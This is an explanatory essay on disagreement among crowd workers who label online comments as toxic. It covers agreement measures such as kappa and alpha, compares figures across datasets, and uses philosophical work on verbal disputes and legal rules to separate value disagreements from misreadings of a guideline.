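# Value disagreement and misunderstanding in crowd-sourced labels of toxic content

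## How comments are labelled as toxic and how disagreement is measured

In toxic comment annotation, annotators read online comments and record whether each one is toxic, which roughly means rude, hateful or likely to drive people out of a conversation. Most annotators are crowd workers, who take small paid tasks through an online platform. Companies and researchers use the labels to train classifiers, programs that score far more comments than any team of moderators could read, and to check how often those programs make mistakes.

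Several annotators usually label the same comment, and they often disagree. Some disagree because they have different views of what should count as toxic, and others because they misread the comment or the instructions or clicked the wrong box. Both kinds of disagreement are stored as a mix of yeses and noes, and the usual ways of processing the data don't distinguish them.

### From comment to classifier

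Researchers first choose which comments to label. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) wanted to build a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, which held 63 million comments. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments were attacks, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, taken from around the time of each block. Of those, 16.9% were attacks. Most projects enrich their samples in a similar way because toxic comments are rare. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) estimated that no more than 3% of tweets are harmful. A common shortcut is to search for slurs. For *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) drew about 25,000 tweets that contained words from a public list of hate terms.

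The next step is to write the guideline, the rule or question that annotators apply. Wulczyn and his co-authors tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it also shifts the question towards what people already agree on.

On the Wikipedia project, at least ten annotators labelled each comment. Each annotator first had to score at least 70% on a ten-question test, which removed roughly the worst 2%, and further test questions made up a tenth of the task itself. Such tests catch people who click at random, but they can also catch a careful person whose idea of an attack differs from the researchers'.

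Researchers usually combine annotators' answers into one label by majority vote, so a comment that six of ten annotators call an attack gets the same label as one that all ten call an attack. When the vote is close, the label can also depend on which annotators are chosen. If 60% of all available annotators would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five will still return a majority for "not toxic" about 32% of the time. Some datasets instead keep the fraction of annotators who chose a label, including the one described in *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023).

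Finally, the researchers train a classifier on the merged labels. The Wikipedia classifier predicted annotators' judgments about as well as three annotators' combined judgments could, and its makers ran it on all 63 million comments.

Large language models have since taken over part of the labelling. GPT-4o labelled 125,000 training comments for *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset built from Reddit threads in six languages, and fluent speakers labelled just under 3,000 test comments. For *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025), six students labelled some 11,500 of roughly 300,000 examples, and models labelled the rest. Projects like these use the human labels mainly as the standard for judging models, so disagreement among the human labellers determines what counts as a model's mistake.

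### What the word covers

Toxicity has no standard definition, and the published ones differ a lot. The best known comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) gives this definition as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" enough that someone would want to leave the conversation. Annotators applied Jigsaw's guideline to 1.8 million news-site and forum comments, choosing between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and 8% of the comments were labelled toxic.

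Davidson and his co-authors asked about a much narrower category, hate speech, which they defined as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. A separate label, "offensive", covered tweets that used crude or insulting words but did not meet this definition. They warned annotators that no single word, however offensive, makes a tweet hateful.

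Atil and colleagues used a broader definition of toxicity that includes hate speech, abusive language, sexual harassment, and aggressive swearing aimed at no social group. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) defines toxic language as communication that causes emotional or psychological harm, and its examples include sarcastic jabs and jokes at someone's expense.

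A comment's label can depend on the definition annotators are given. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) discusses a reply that begins "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow" and goes on to bet that its target wins plenty of people over. The reply attacks no group, so it is not hate speech in Davidson's sense, but it easily fits the Balkan definition because it is a sarcastic jab. Under Jigsaw's wording, the label depends on whether the annotator reads the reply as harassment or merely as dry, and on who they think the "someone" who might leave is. The ToxiREX guideline asks whether a comment *might be perceived as* toxic, and an annotator can say yes to that while finding the comment harmless. Two annotators who would disagree on Jigsaw's question could therefore agree on this one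 without either changing their view of the comment.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of comments that two annotators label the same way. Its weakness is that annotators who pay no attention also agree some of the time, and most of the time when toxic comments are rare.

Take two annotators who each mark 10% of comments toxic, entirely at random. Both say "not toxic" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of comments and both say "toxic" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree 82% of the time without having read a word. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain the standard correction. Write $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance. The coefficient is the part of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved:

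$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

If the two annotators agree on 90% of comments, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The drop from 90% to 0.44 is reasonable given the counts. Out of 100 comments, each annotator marked 10 as toxic, but only 5 of these were the same. They therefore agreed on a third of the 15 comments that at least one of them marked as toxic.

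That calculation covers two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends it to larger panels by counting pairs. Five annotators form ten pairs. If they split 3 to 2 on a comment, four of the ten pairs agree; if they split 4 to 1, six do. Averaging over all comments gives $A_o$, and the overall share of each label gives $A_e$. (Cohen's kappa, common in two-person studies, differs only in estimating chance from each annotator's own habits.)

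Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the example, that is 1 − 0.10/0.18, again about 0.44. Crowdsourcing projects often use alpha because it can be calculated when labels are missing or when some comments have more raters than others. It can also count "toxic" against "very toxic" as a smaller disagreement than "not toxic" against "very toxic". For yes-or-no labels on a large dataset, alpha is almost equal to Fleiss' kappa.

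All these coefficients fall when one label is rare, even if the annotators are just as careful. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give the example of two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 53. Nearly all the eyes passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equal, still with 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

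Cohen's kappa depends on how common toxic comments are in the sample as well as on how often annotators agree. In a small check for *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two annotators looked for personal attacks in 100 comments and agreed on 96, but kappa was only 0.69, which implies that about 7 of the comments were attacks. If half had been attacks, the same 96 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.92. A team can therefore raise its kappa by adding toxic comments to its sample, without making its annotators any more reliable.

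### How much annotators agree

Most toxicity scores fall in the middle of the range. The newest figure comes from *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of Punjabi songs for which four annotators labelled the same 158 segments.

| Source | Who labelled | Label | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulczyn and colleagues | Crowd workers | Personal attack | Alpha | 0.45 |
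| Dutta and colleagues | Annotators of the 2017 Civil Comments data | Toxicity | Alpha | 0.14 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Three annotator groups, 2022 | Toxicity | Alpha | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Dutta and colleagues | Two expert groups, 2023 | Toxicity | Alpha | 0.27 and 0.40 |
| Atil and colleagues | Trained students | Toxicity | Alpha | 0.56 |
| *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* | The two authors | Toxicity | Cohen's kappa | 0.87 |
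| Schouten and colleagues | Experts or students, three per language | Possible toxicity | Fleiss' kappa | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* | Four annotators | Toxicity | Fleiss' kappa | 0.65 |

Content analysts often ask for an alpha of 0.8 and treat 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Only the Balkan dataset reaches either threshold, and all its labels came from two co-authors who knew the videos under discussion. Many papers instead use a more lenient verbal scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Kowalska and her colleagues call such cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, and ranking these datasets by them would be a mistake because the rarity of toxic comments affects the scores.

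Training does not obviously fix the problem, since the students in the table had been through three rounds of it. Dutta's experts with five or more years of experience agreed less (0.27) than those with one year (0.40). That comparison covers only ten people and 50 comments, and the researchers chose the comments by how much earlier annotators had disagreed about them. It is therefore weak evidence about the effect of experience and a poor guide to agreement on ordinary comments.

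A more telling pattern is that annotators often agree better about profanity than about toxicity. On the Punjabi songs kappa was 0.84 for profanity and 0.65 for toxicity. In Dutta's less experienced expert group the gap was 0.81 to 0.40. These are the same people looking at the same texts, and someone who was not paying attention would miss swear words too. Inattention alone is thus a poor explanation for the gap, at least among small, motivated teams. (In one of the 2022 groups both figures were 0.24.)

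Percentage agreement can make annotators seem more consistent than they were. Davidson and colleagues report an agreement score of 92%, supplied by the crowdsourcing platform, but their own breakdown has all annotators agreeing on only about 66% of tweets. With three annotators per tweet, that means roughly 77% of pairs agreed, so the platform must have used another formula. A majority of annotators labelled 5% of tweets as hate speech, but the label was unanimous for only 1.3%, so about three quarters of the tweets labelled as hate speech had at least one annotator who chose a different label.

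### One split, several causes

If five annotators split 3 to 2 on a comment, four of the ten pairs of annotators agree. The agreement coefficient uses that proportion regardless of why the annotators disagreed.

When two of five annotators disagree with the other three, the two may have made a careless mistake. Davidson and his co-authors found a tweet labelled as hate speech that asked why nobody boycotts the "racist" team name Redskins. They suspected, from the tweet alone and without asking the annotators, that the annotators had skimmed it and reacted to the slur. The comment may also be ambiguous, like the "zinger" reply, whose tone can't be determined from the text. The guideline may not cover the case, such as a comment that quotes an insult in order to complain about it. The Wikipedia question had a separate answer option for quoted attacks, but many guidelines don't address them.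 An annotator may also have misunderstood the rule and applied a private one. Or all five may have understood the comment and the rule in the same way but hold different values, and so disagree about whether, for example, harsh mockery of a religion should count as toxic.

The theory behind agreement coefficients does not account for disagreement over values. Artstein and Poesio write that if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the annotation scheme does not suit the data. That assumption is fair for grammatical categories, but not obviously for toxicity. They also warn that good agreement does not guarantee valid labels, since annotators may share a prejudice. Davidson's annotators tended to label racist and homophobic words as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive, and the coefficient rose where they all did so.

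Dutta and colleagues take their low alphas as evidence that each annotator brings a different perspective. They may be right, but careless clicking would lower alpha too. In a chapter on agreement studies, Artstein notes more generally that a single coefficient may hide variation among items, labels and annotators.

Schouten and colleagues examined why their annotators disagreed, though on a label other than toxicity. After marking a comment as possibly toxic, the annotators described what it implied. In English, their kappa for the type of implication was 0.06, barely above chance. They then reviewed 47 English comments and classified their disagreements. Before this review, their answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where both answers were true, at least 72% matched on every question, so there was rather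 little real conflict behind the near-zero kappa. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible interpretations. The sample is small and includes only comments whose toxicity the annotators had already agreed on, so these shares do not carry over to toxicity labels.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. A second look fixes a slip, and an example or a short correction fixes a misunderstanding. An ambiguous comment needs more context, such as the rest of the thread, or a label of "unclear". A gap in the guideline calls for a revised guideline. None of these remedies resolves a clash of values. Hiring more annotators doesn't either, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how many people hold each view. Someone has to decide whose standard applies, or find a use for both labels.

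## What separates a value disagreement from a different reading of the rule

In an experiment where annotators discussed toxicity labels, one comment was "Look it up on google yourself. You are an adult. lol." It is mild enough that people could disagree about it for almost any reason. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, both apply Jigsaw's guideline on comments that would make someone want to leave the conversation. Ana labels the comment toxic and Ben doesn't. Their beliefs could differ in at least six ways.

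### Six stories behind one split

The simplest explanation is a *slip*, a label given through inattention that the annotator would correct on a second look without anyone's help. Ana skims the comment, misreads "You are an adult" as "You are an idiot", and clicks "toxic". Her label doesn't reflect any difference of opinion with Ben.

In a *misunderstanding*, the annotator applies a different rule from the one in the guideline, or judges a different object, and is willing to change the label once told. Rereading the comment doesn't correct the error. Ben might believe that only slurs and swear words count as toxic, and he would find no swear word in the comment however often he reread it. Or he might know the rule but think he should judge the whole exchange, most of which is friendly. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes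 an error of this second kind, in which some annotators asked to judge a chatbot's reply marked harmless replies unsafe because of what the user had written.

An *ambiguous comment* is one whose meaning or intent nobody can settle from the text shown. Ana thinks the writer is sneering at a stranger who asked an honest question. Ben thinks the writer is teasing a friend, and points to the "lol". Each would accept the other's label if they read the comment the same way, because Ana agrees that teasing between friends is harmless and Ben agrees that sneering drives strangers away. They need the rest of the thread. If it is gone, no instruction will make them agree on a label, even though they agree on what should count as toxic.

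A *gap in the guideline* is a case where the guideline can reasonably be read in more than one way. Suppose Ana and Ben both have the thread and agree that the writer is brushing off a stranger. The guideline requires that "someone" would want to leave, which Ana takes to mean the person who got the reply and Ben takes to mean an ordinary reader of the page. Neither has missed anything, and there is no correct answer until somebody adds one to the guideline. Ben's earlier belief that only swear words counted was different because it could be corrected from the guideline as written, since people can plainly be rude without swearing.

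Ana and Ben may also differ in *threshold*, the severity at which they start to apply the label. For example, both might rate the comment 3 out of 10 for rudeness, but Ana labels comments toxic from 2 and Ben from 5. Their thresholds may differ because the guideline has no numerical scale and they guessed differently where the researchers want the line. Or Ben may have chosen 5 because he thinks a forum should tolerate bluntness. A few worked examples near the line would probably make their labels agree in either case, but if Ben wants bluntness tolerated, he will still think the line is in the wrong place.

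A *value disagreement* is a disagreement about what ought to count as toxic that remains even when annotators agree on the facts and on what the guideline means. Ana and Ben both know the thread, and they agree about how harshly the writer is talking down to a stranger. They also read the guideline the same way. Ana thinks small humiliations like this ought to count as toxic, because newcomers who get a few of them stop asking questions. Ben thinks it is acceptable for adults to tell each other to look things up.

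Part of that last dispute may be factual. If Ben doubts that newcomers leave over such replies, data on who keeps posting could change his mind. Jigsaw's wording can lead to factual disputes of this kind because labelers have to predict whether someone would leave. If Ana and Ben agree on the prediction but still disagree about how much plain speaking a forum should give up to keep a given number of newcomers, they have a value disagreement.

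The instructions determine whether a value disagreement shows up in the labels. In *descriptive annotation*, researchers ask annotators for their own judgment, so Ana's and Ben's labels reflect their values. In *prescriptive annotation*, researchers ask annotators to apply a given rule whether or not they agree with it. If Ana and Ben both comply, their labels match even though their views differ.

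### Taking the word "toxic" away

Philosophers have a test for whether two people disagree about the world or only about what a word means. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* starts from an example by William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The question is whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Once people separate the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word in it means.

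People often can't define the words they use, so Chalmers proposes a test that needs no definitions, the *method of elimination*:

1. Ban the disputed word, and its obvious synonyms with it.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one. As a rough check, settling the new sentence either way should lead reasonable people to agree on the old one.
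3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If there is none, it is wholly verbal, with one exception that matters a good deal for toxicity.

For disputes about what something *is*, he suggests a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit, which replaces the disputed word with two new ones, one for each party's definition. Let toxic₁ mean "would make the person addressed want to leave" and toxic₂ mean "would make an ordinary reader want to leave". In the story about "someone", Ana and Ben agree that the comment is toxic₁ and not toxic₂. If they have nothing left to argue about, their dispute was verbal. If Ana thinks moderators should hide toxic₁ comments and Ben thinks such comments should stay up, they have a value disagreement that the shared word obscured.

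Unlike James's quarrelling party, annotators are supposed to defer to somebody else's definition. Chalmers considers a version of the squirrel case in which both speakers defer to their community's usage. They then mean the same thing by "go round", and one of them is wrong about what it means. Chalmers still counts the dispute as verbal because settling the usage would end it. A misunderstanding of a guideline works the same way. When the guideline has a gap, however, the authority that Ana and Ben defer to has not decided the question.

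Chalmers points out that people can also agree verbally while meaning different things. Suppose Ana labels the comment toxic because it is condescending, while Ben labels it toxic because it sends someone off to Google and he takes "leave the conversation" literally. Any agreement coefficient counts their labels as agreeing.

The test has an exception for basic moral words. Imagine a Kantian and a consequentialist who agree on every nonmoral fact about an act but disagree about whether it is right. If we ban "right", they will argue about what one "ought" to do. If we ban "ought" too, they soon can't state their disagreement at all. Chalmers thinks they have run out of vocabulary, not that they differ only over words. He calls a dispute like this, which nobody can restate in more basic terms, a *bedrock* dispute. Researchers running an annotation project therefore can't ban every evaluative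 word. If they ban "toxic", "rude", "acceptable" and "should", Ana and Ben can no longer state their disagreement, and the researchers may wrongly attribute it to terminology.

A verbal dispute need not be trivial. Chalmers usually finds such disputes pointless, but he makes exceptions for contracts, law and loaded words such as "torture", where a decision about the word has consequences. A toxicity label is such a case, at least where a platform uses it to hide comments. He also allows for partly verbal disputes, and a split over toxicity could easily be one.

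### Arguing about how to use a word

If people can disagree about what a loaded word ought to cover, then finding that Ana and Ben define "toxic" differently doesn't settle whether they disagree about values. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) build a theory on this point in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*. In one of their examples, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste a chili. Oscar calls it spicy and Callie says it isn't. Both know exactly how it tastes, and each is right by his or her own threshold. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so each is using the word to press for his or her own threshold as the standard. Plunkett and Sundell call this a *metalinguistic negotiation*.

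They contrast it with an example from the linguist Chris Barker. A visitor at a party asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host points to a man they can both see and says he is tall. A guest who contradicts the host is disputing a fact about local usage. In the chili case, there is much less reason to think any standard existed before the cooks started arguing.

If researchers have fixed a threshold for toxicity and illustrated it with examples, two annotators may label a comment differently because one of them is wrong about where that threshold lies. If the researchers asked for personal judgments, the annotators can disagree without either having misunderstood the task. So the same pair of labels, based on the same personal thresholds, can contain a mistake in one project but not in another.

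The example closest to toxicity is a dispute over whether waterboarding is torture. One speaker says it is, following the United Nations definition, which covers severe suffering inflicted to get information or to punish. The other says it isn't, following a former US Justice Department standard, which required pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Both may know what waterboarding involves, and each is right by his own definition, but they disagree about which definition belongs in a debate about the treatment of prisoners. "Toxic", like "torture", is a word of condemnation, and Ana and Ben may likewise disagree about which definition of it should apply.

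Ana and Ben may also not disagree at all. Plunkett and Sundell hold that two people disagree only if they accept beliefs, plans, preferences or the like that place incompatible demands on them. The people need never have met, so this account can cover annotators who work alone. Different labels are not enough to meet this standard. "I find this toxic" and "I don't" are compatible reports, just as one person can like hot food and another not. Ana and Ben disagree if they also hold incompatible views about, for instance, what the forum should do with the comment, but descriptive labels alone don't show whether they do.

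Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some value disputes are about words but argues that this account reverses the order of justification, because it has speakers negotiate the best use of a word based on the social role the word already has. The worry is plausible for toxicity. Ana presumably objects to condescension because she thinks it does harm, not because it falls under a label that gets comments removed, and the harm is her reason for wanting the label to cover it. If so, asking annotators to define "toxic" will uncover differences in usage, but researchers would also have to ask for reasons to find the values behind those differences.

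### Whether the rule covers it, and whether it should

A guideline is a rule as well as a definition, and legal philosophers have long argued about how far a rule's wording determines how it applies. The standard example comes from a 1957 lecture by the British philosopher H.L.A. Hart, to which Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule clearly bans a car, but it is debatable whether it bans a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. He argued that a general word needs a "core of settled meaning" for people to communicate at all, and that this core is surrounded by a penumbra of such debatable cases.

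Hart thought law could not do without such words. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he notes that law has to work mainly through general standards because nobody can give every individual a separate order for every occasion. He called the uncertainty at the edges of rules their *open texture*. According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, he saw it as an advantage because it leaves room for a reasonable interpretation in situations the rule-makers did not foresee.

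A toxicity guideline also has open texture, and one that covers millions of comments will always have gaps. A string of slurs and threats is in the core, and "You are an adult. lol" is in the penumbra. If the researchers added that condescension counts, they would settle some cases but start arguments about others, such as whether reminding someone of their age is condescending.

Hart also insisted on a separation that is useful here. As Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* puts it, "is this the law?" is one question and "is it a morally good law?" is another. For an annotator, the corresponding questions are whether the comment breaks the rule and whether the rule should forbid it. Ana and Ben can agree or disagree on each, which gives four combinations:

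| | They agree on whether the rule should forbid it | They disagree on whether the rule should forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| **They agree on whether it breaks the rule** | Same label, no dispute | Same label, hidden value disagreement |
| **They disagree on whether it breaks the rule** | Different labels, same values | Different labels, different values |

In the top right cell, both accept that the guideline covers condescension, and Ben labels the comment toxic even though he thinks the rule is fussy. In the bottom left, both want condescension covered, but Ben thinks the guideline covers only open insults, so he reluctantly labels the comment "not toxic". Clarifying the guideline would permanently end that disagreement. In the bottom right, Ben thinks the guideline covers only open insults and is glad that it does. Clarifying it would change his label but leave him annoyed.

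When annotators follow a prescriptive guideline without slips, their labels show whether they read the rule the same way (the row) but not whether they share values (the column). Two people can give matching labels despite a value disagreement, and a split can occur between people with the same values. In the bottom row, values may also influence how someone reads the rule. Ben may read it narrowly because he wants it to be narrow, but he would give the same label as someone who reads it narrowly and wishes it were broader.

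### How annotation researchers divide disagreement

Researchers who study annotators have drawn up several lists of the causes of disagreement, and most of them put the boundary around values somewhere else. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, a study of crowd workers, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) report Garbayo's distinction between two kinds of disagreement among experts. *Verbal* disagreement occurs when mismatched terminology leads to misunderstanding. *Legitimate* disagreement, which might seem to cover values, arises when experts interpret the same evidence differently. This second category fits Ana and Ben when they puzzle over the "lol", but not obviously when they agree on everything about the comment except whether such comments should be allowed.

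Schaekermann and colleagues also describe an older scheme, which attributes expert disagreement to the expert's personality, missing information or different ways of defining the problem. Its personality category includes incompetence, venality and ideology, so it doesn't separate sincere conviction from corruption. In their own study, they gave crowd workers six reasons for disagreement to choose from. "Fuzzy Definition" was for cases where people might have different definitions in mind, and "Subjective Case" was for answers that depend heavily on personal preferences and taste. Someone who defines a word differently because of their values could reasonably choose either.

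*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of earlier research, gives the most detailed list of causes of disagreement about toxicity. It sorts them into four groups: differences among annotators, problems with the comments, unclear instructions and randomness. The instructions group separates "template misunderstandings", where annotators get the instructions wrong, from "template ambiguity", where the instructions don't define a correct choice. Another category covers annotators who know the same things but hold different opinions, without anyone being in error.

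| Kind of split | Garbayo, as reported by Schaekermann and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Oesterling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | No category | Random error | Operational failure |
| Misunderstanding | Verbal | Template misunderstanding | Operational failure |
| Ambiguous comment | Legitimate | Confusing comment or missing context | No category |
| Gap in the guideline | Verbal | Template ambiguity | Policy ambiguity |
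| Value disagreement | No category | Subjectivity in opinions | Value pluralism |

None of the three lists thresholds separately, although Schaekermann and colleagues mention Kairam and Heer's earlier finding that crowd workers can disagree because some read a category more liberally than others.

Zhang and colleagues also make a broader distinction between reducible disagreement, which shrinks as annotators get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible disagreement, which doesn't. They match irreducible disagreement with differing beliefs and opinions, but the match is rough. If the thread around Ana and Ben's comment is lost, their disagreement about the "lol" is irreducible in practice, even though it has nothing to do with values. Values can also change. Zhang and colleagues note that an annotator's beliefs may shift over time, leading the same person to label the same comment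 differently later.

In the survey's example, annotators label anything with a curse word toxic for two different reasons. Some do it because scanning for curse words is quick, and others because they believe such words are toxic wherever they appear. Both groups produce the same data on a first pass, but those who were scanning would often change the label after reading the comment properly, while those who hold the belief would not.

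The 2026 division by Oesterling and colleagues is the simplest of the three and covers the safety of AI outputs, including toxicity. *Operational failure* means that annotators misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. *Policy ambiguity* means that the policy's wording leaves room for interpretation, as when a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether someone may quote such language to teach about it. *Value pluralism* means that annotators hold different views of what is harmful. In cases of value pluralism, Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberating about whose views to include.

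Oesterling and colleagues' own examples show how hard the distinction is to apply. Some annotators marked a chatbot's reply unsafe because it changed the subject instead of correcting the user. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as policy ambiguity, since the instructions didn't settle whether changing the subject was good enough. They also report that millennials objected more than older annotators when a chatbot answered a flat-earth claim by chatting about Mount Everest, which they classify as value pluralism. In both cases, people objected to a chatbot that avoided the issue. Oesterling and colleagues classified the objection differently when it turned out to be more common in one age group, but a group can share a reading of unclear instructions as easily as it can share a value. They acknowledge that the models they built to find such patterns show what annotators disagree on but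 not why.

### Whether filling a gap is already a value choice

A serious objection to all these schemes is that nobody can fill a gap in a rule without making a value choice, so "different readings of the rule" are really value disagreements. Suppose the researchers discover that "someone" is ambiguous and have to pick a meaning. Picking the person addressed protects sensitive newcomers but disadvantages blunt regulars, while picking an ordinary reader favours the regulars. A dictionary won't tell them which to choose. If the researchers can't decide without weighing newcomers against regulars, Ana and Ben probably couldn't either when they filled the same gap on their own.

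Oesterling and colleagues concede that clarifying a policy often requires normative choices and that apparent ambiguity may turn out to be a disagreement about values. Their example is a policy that AI outputs should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clarification of that policy would favour one idea of brotherhood over others.

According to Schauer's (2008) summary of the debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that the language of a rule could never determine a legal outcome by itself, in Hart's core as well as in the penumbra. Fuller asks what the park rule means for a group of patriots who want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order and is undoubtedly a vehicle. His other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police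 arrest a passenger who is waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger slept, but a sensible judge may well want to fine the man with the blanket. Fuller thought easy cases are easy because everyone can see roughly what the rule is for.

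If Fuller is right, the objection also applies to misunderstandings. When Ben thinks that only swear words are toxic, he is wrong about a word, but he also has a different idea of what the guideline is for. Ideas about what rules are for seem to involve values.

The best reply is that reading a rule does involve values, but they are the values of whoever wrote the rule, and what that person wanted is a question of fact. Fuller's judge has to know the purpose of the railway law, but he doesn't have to approve of it. He could think the law cruel to people with nowhere else to sleep and still find that the man with the blanket broke it. Similarly, Ben can work out that Jigsaw wants to keep people in conversations, and apply the guideline with that aim in mind, while privately thinking it overprotective.

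This also deals with the problem with "someone". The researchers face a value choice there, but Ana and Ben may each have guessed what the researchers meant and may be happy with either answer. The researchers' choice therefore doesn't show that the two annotators disagreed about values.

After the researchers have chosen a meaning and explained it, they can check which kind of disagreement they have by asking each annotator what label the comment now gets and, separately, whether the choice was a good one. If Ana and Ben now give the same label and neither minds the choice, they had only read the rule differently. If they give the same label but Ben thinks the choice was a bad one, they have a value disagreement that the labels alone would have hidden. Researchers need both answers because a crowd worker who wants more paid work will probably change a label when told to, whatever they think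 of the rule. Even the second answer needs some caution, since Ben may have had no view about the "someone" in the guideline until a researcher asked him for one.

The reply is weaker when the guideline's author had no purpose that would settle the case. Because rules have what Hart called open texture, there will be cases the author never thought of, and the author's aims may conflict in them. Some words also leave the decision to the annotator. Jigsaw's guideline includes "unreasonable", and if the researchers don't explain it, Ben has little to go on except his own sense of what is reasonable. He then interprets the rule by consulting his values, and there may be no fact about whether his values or his reading of the rule produced his label. The same is true of "brotherhood".

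So the objection succeeds against any scheme that sorts comments or guidelines into "ambiguous" and "contested", because the same comment or wording can be both. The distinction works better when applied to annotators. Ben making a slip, or applying his mistaken rule about swear words, is clearly different from Ben understanding the guideline perfectly and thinking it wrong. Some disagreements are partly misunderstanding and partly a difference in values, and these become more common the more a guideline relies on words like "unreasonable". A single round of labels can't show which kind a disagreement is, because that depends on what the annotators would do, and what they would still object to, after someone had explained the rule.

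## Experiments that change the instructions

Researchers can find out how much disagreement comes from an unclear rule by making the rule clearer. They randomly assign annotators to receive either a vague rule or a detailed one, then have everyone label the same comments. If annotators with the detailed rule disagree much less with one another, at least part of the other group's disagreement came from what its instructions left open.

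That conclusion is limited because the experiment measures how much disagreement the instructions allowed, but not how much of it was misunderstanding. Under a vague rule, Ana and Ben can guess differently at what the researchers want, but they can also fall back on their own values. A detailed rule stops both.

### A short definition and a detailed guideline

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) introduced the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* and illustrated it with an experiment on hate speech. They randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20 and asked all of them to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

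The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and was told to ignore what other people might think. The other two groups judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. Of these, the control group got only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members. The prescriptive group could open a detailed guideline instead.

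| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those asked for their own view without a definition, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views even when they are asked to apply a definition. That is plausible, but ambiguous posts could produce the same pattern, since a tweet whose tone is unclear will split both groups.

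The most useful comparison is between the short definition and the detailed guideline, because both groups had to answer the same question. Disagreement fell from 27.5% to 6.3%, so the fuller instructions removed about three quarters of it. Judging from the published figures, the rarer label made up about 20% of answers with the short definition and 17% with the detailed guideline, so a change in how common each label was doesn't explain the rise in kappa.

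The size of the drop may not generalise, for two reasons. The researchers chose only posts on which Davidson's three original annotators had split two to one, so there was more disagreement to remove than in an ordinary sample. Also, only the detailed-guideline group read that the researchers wanted "objective judgments" and that annotators should disregard their own feelings, so this request, rather than the longer rule, may have caused part of the drop.

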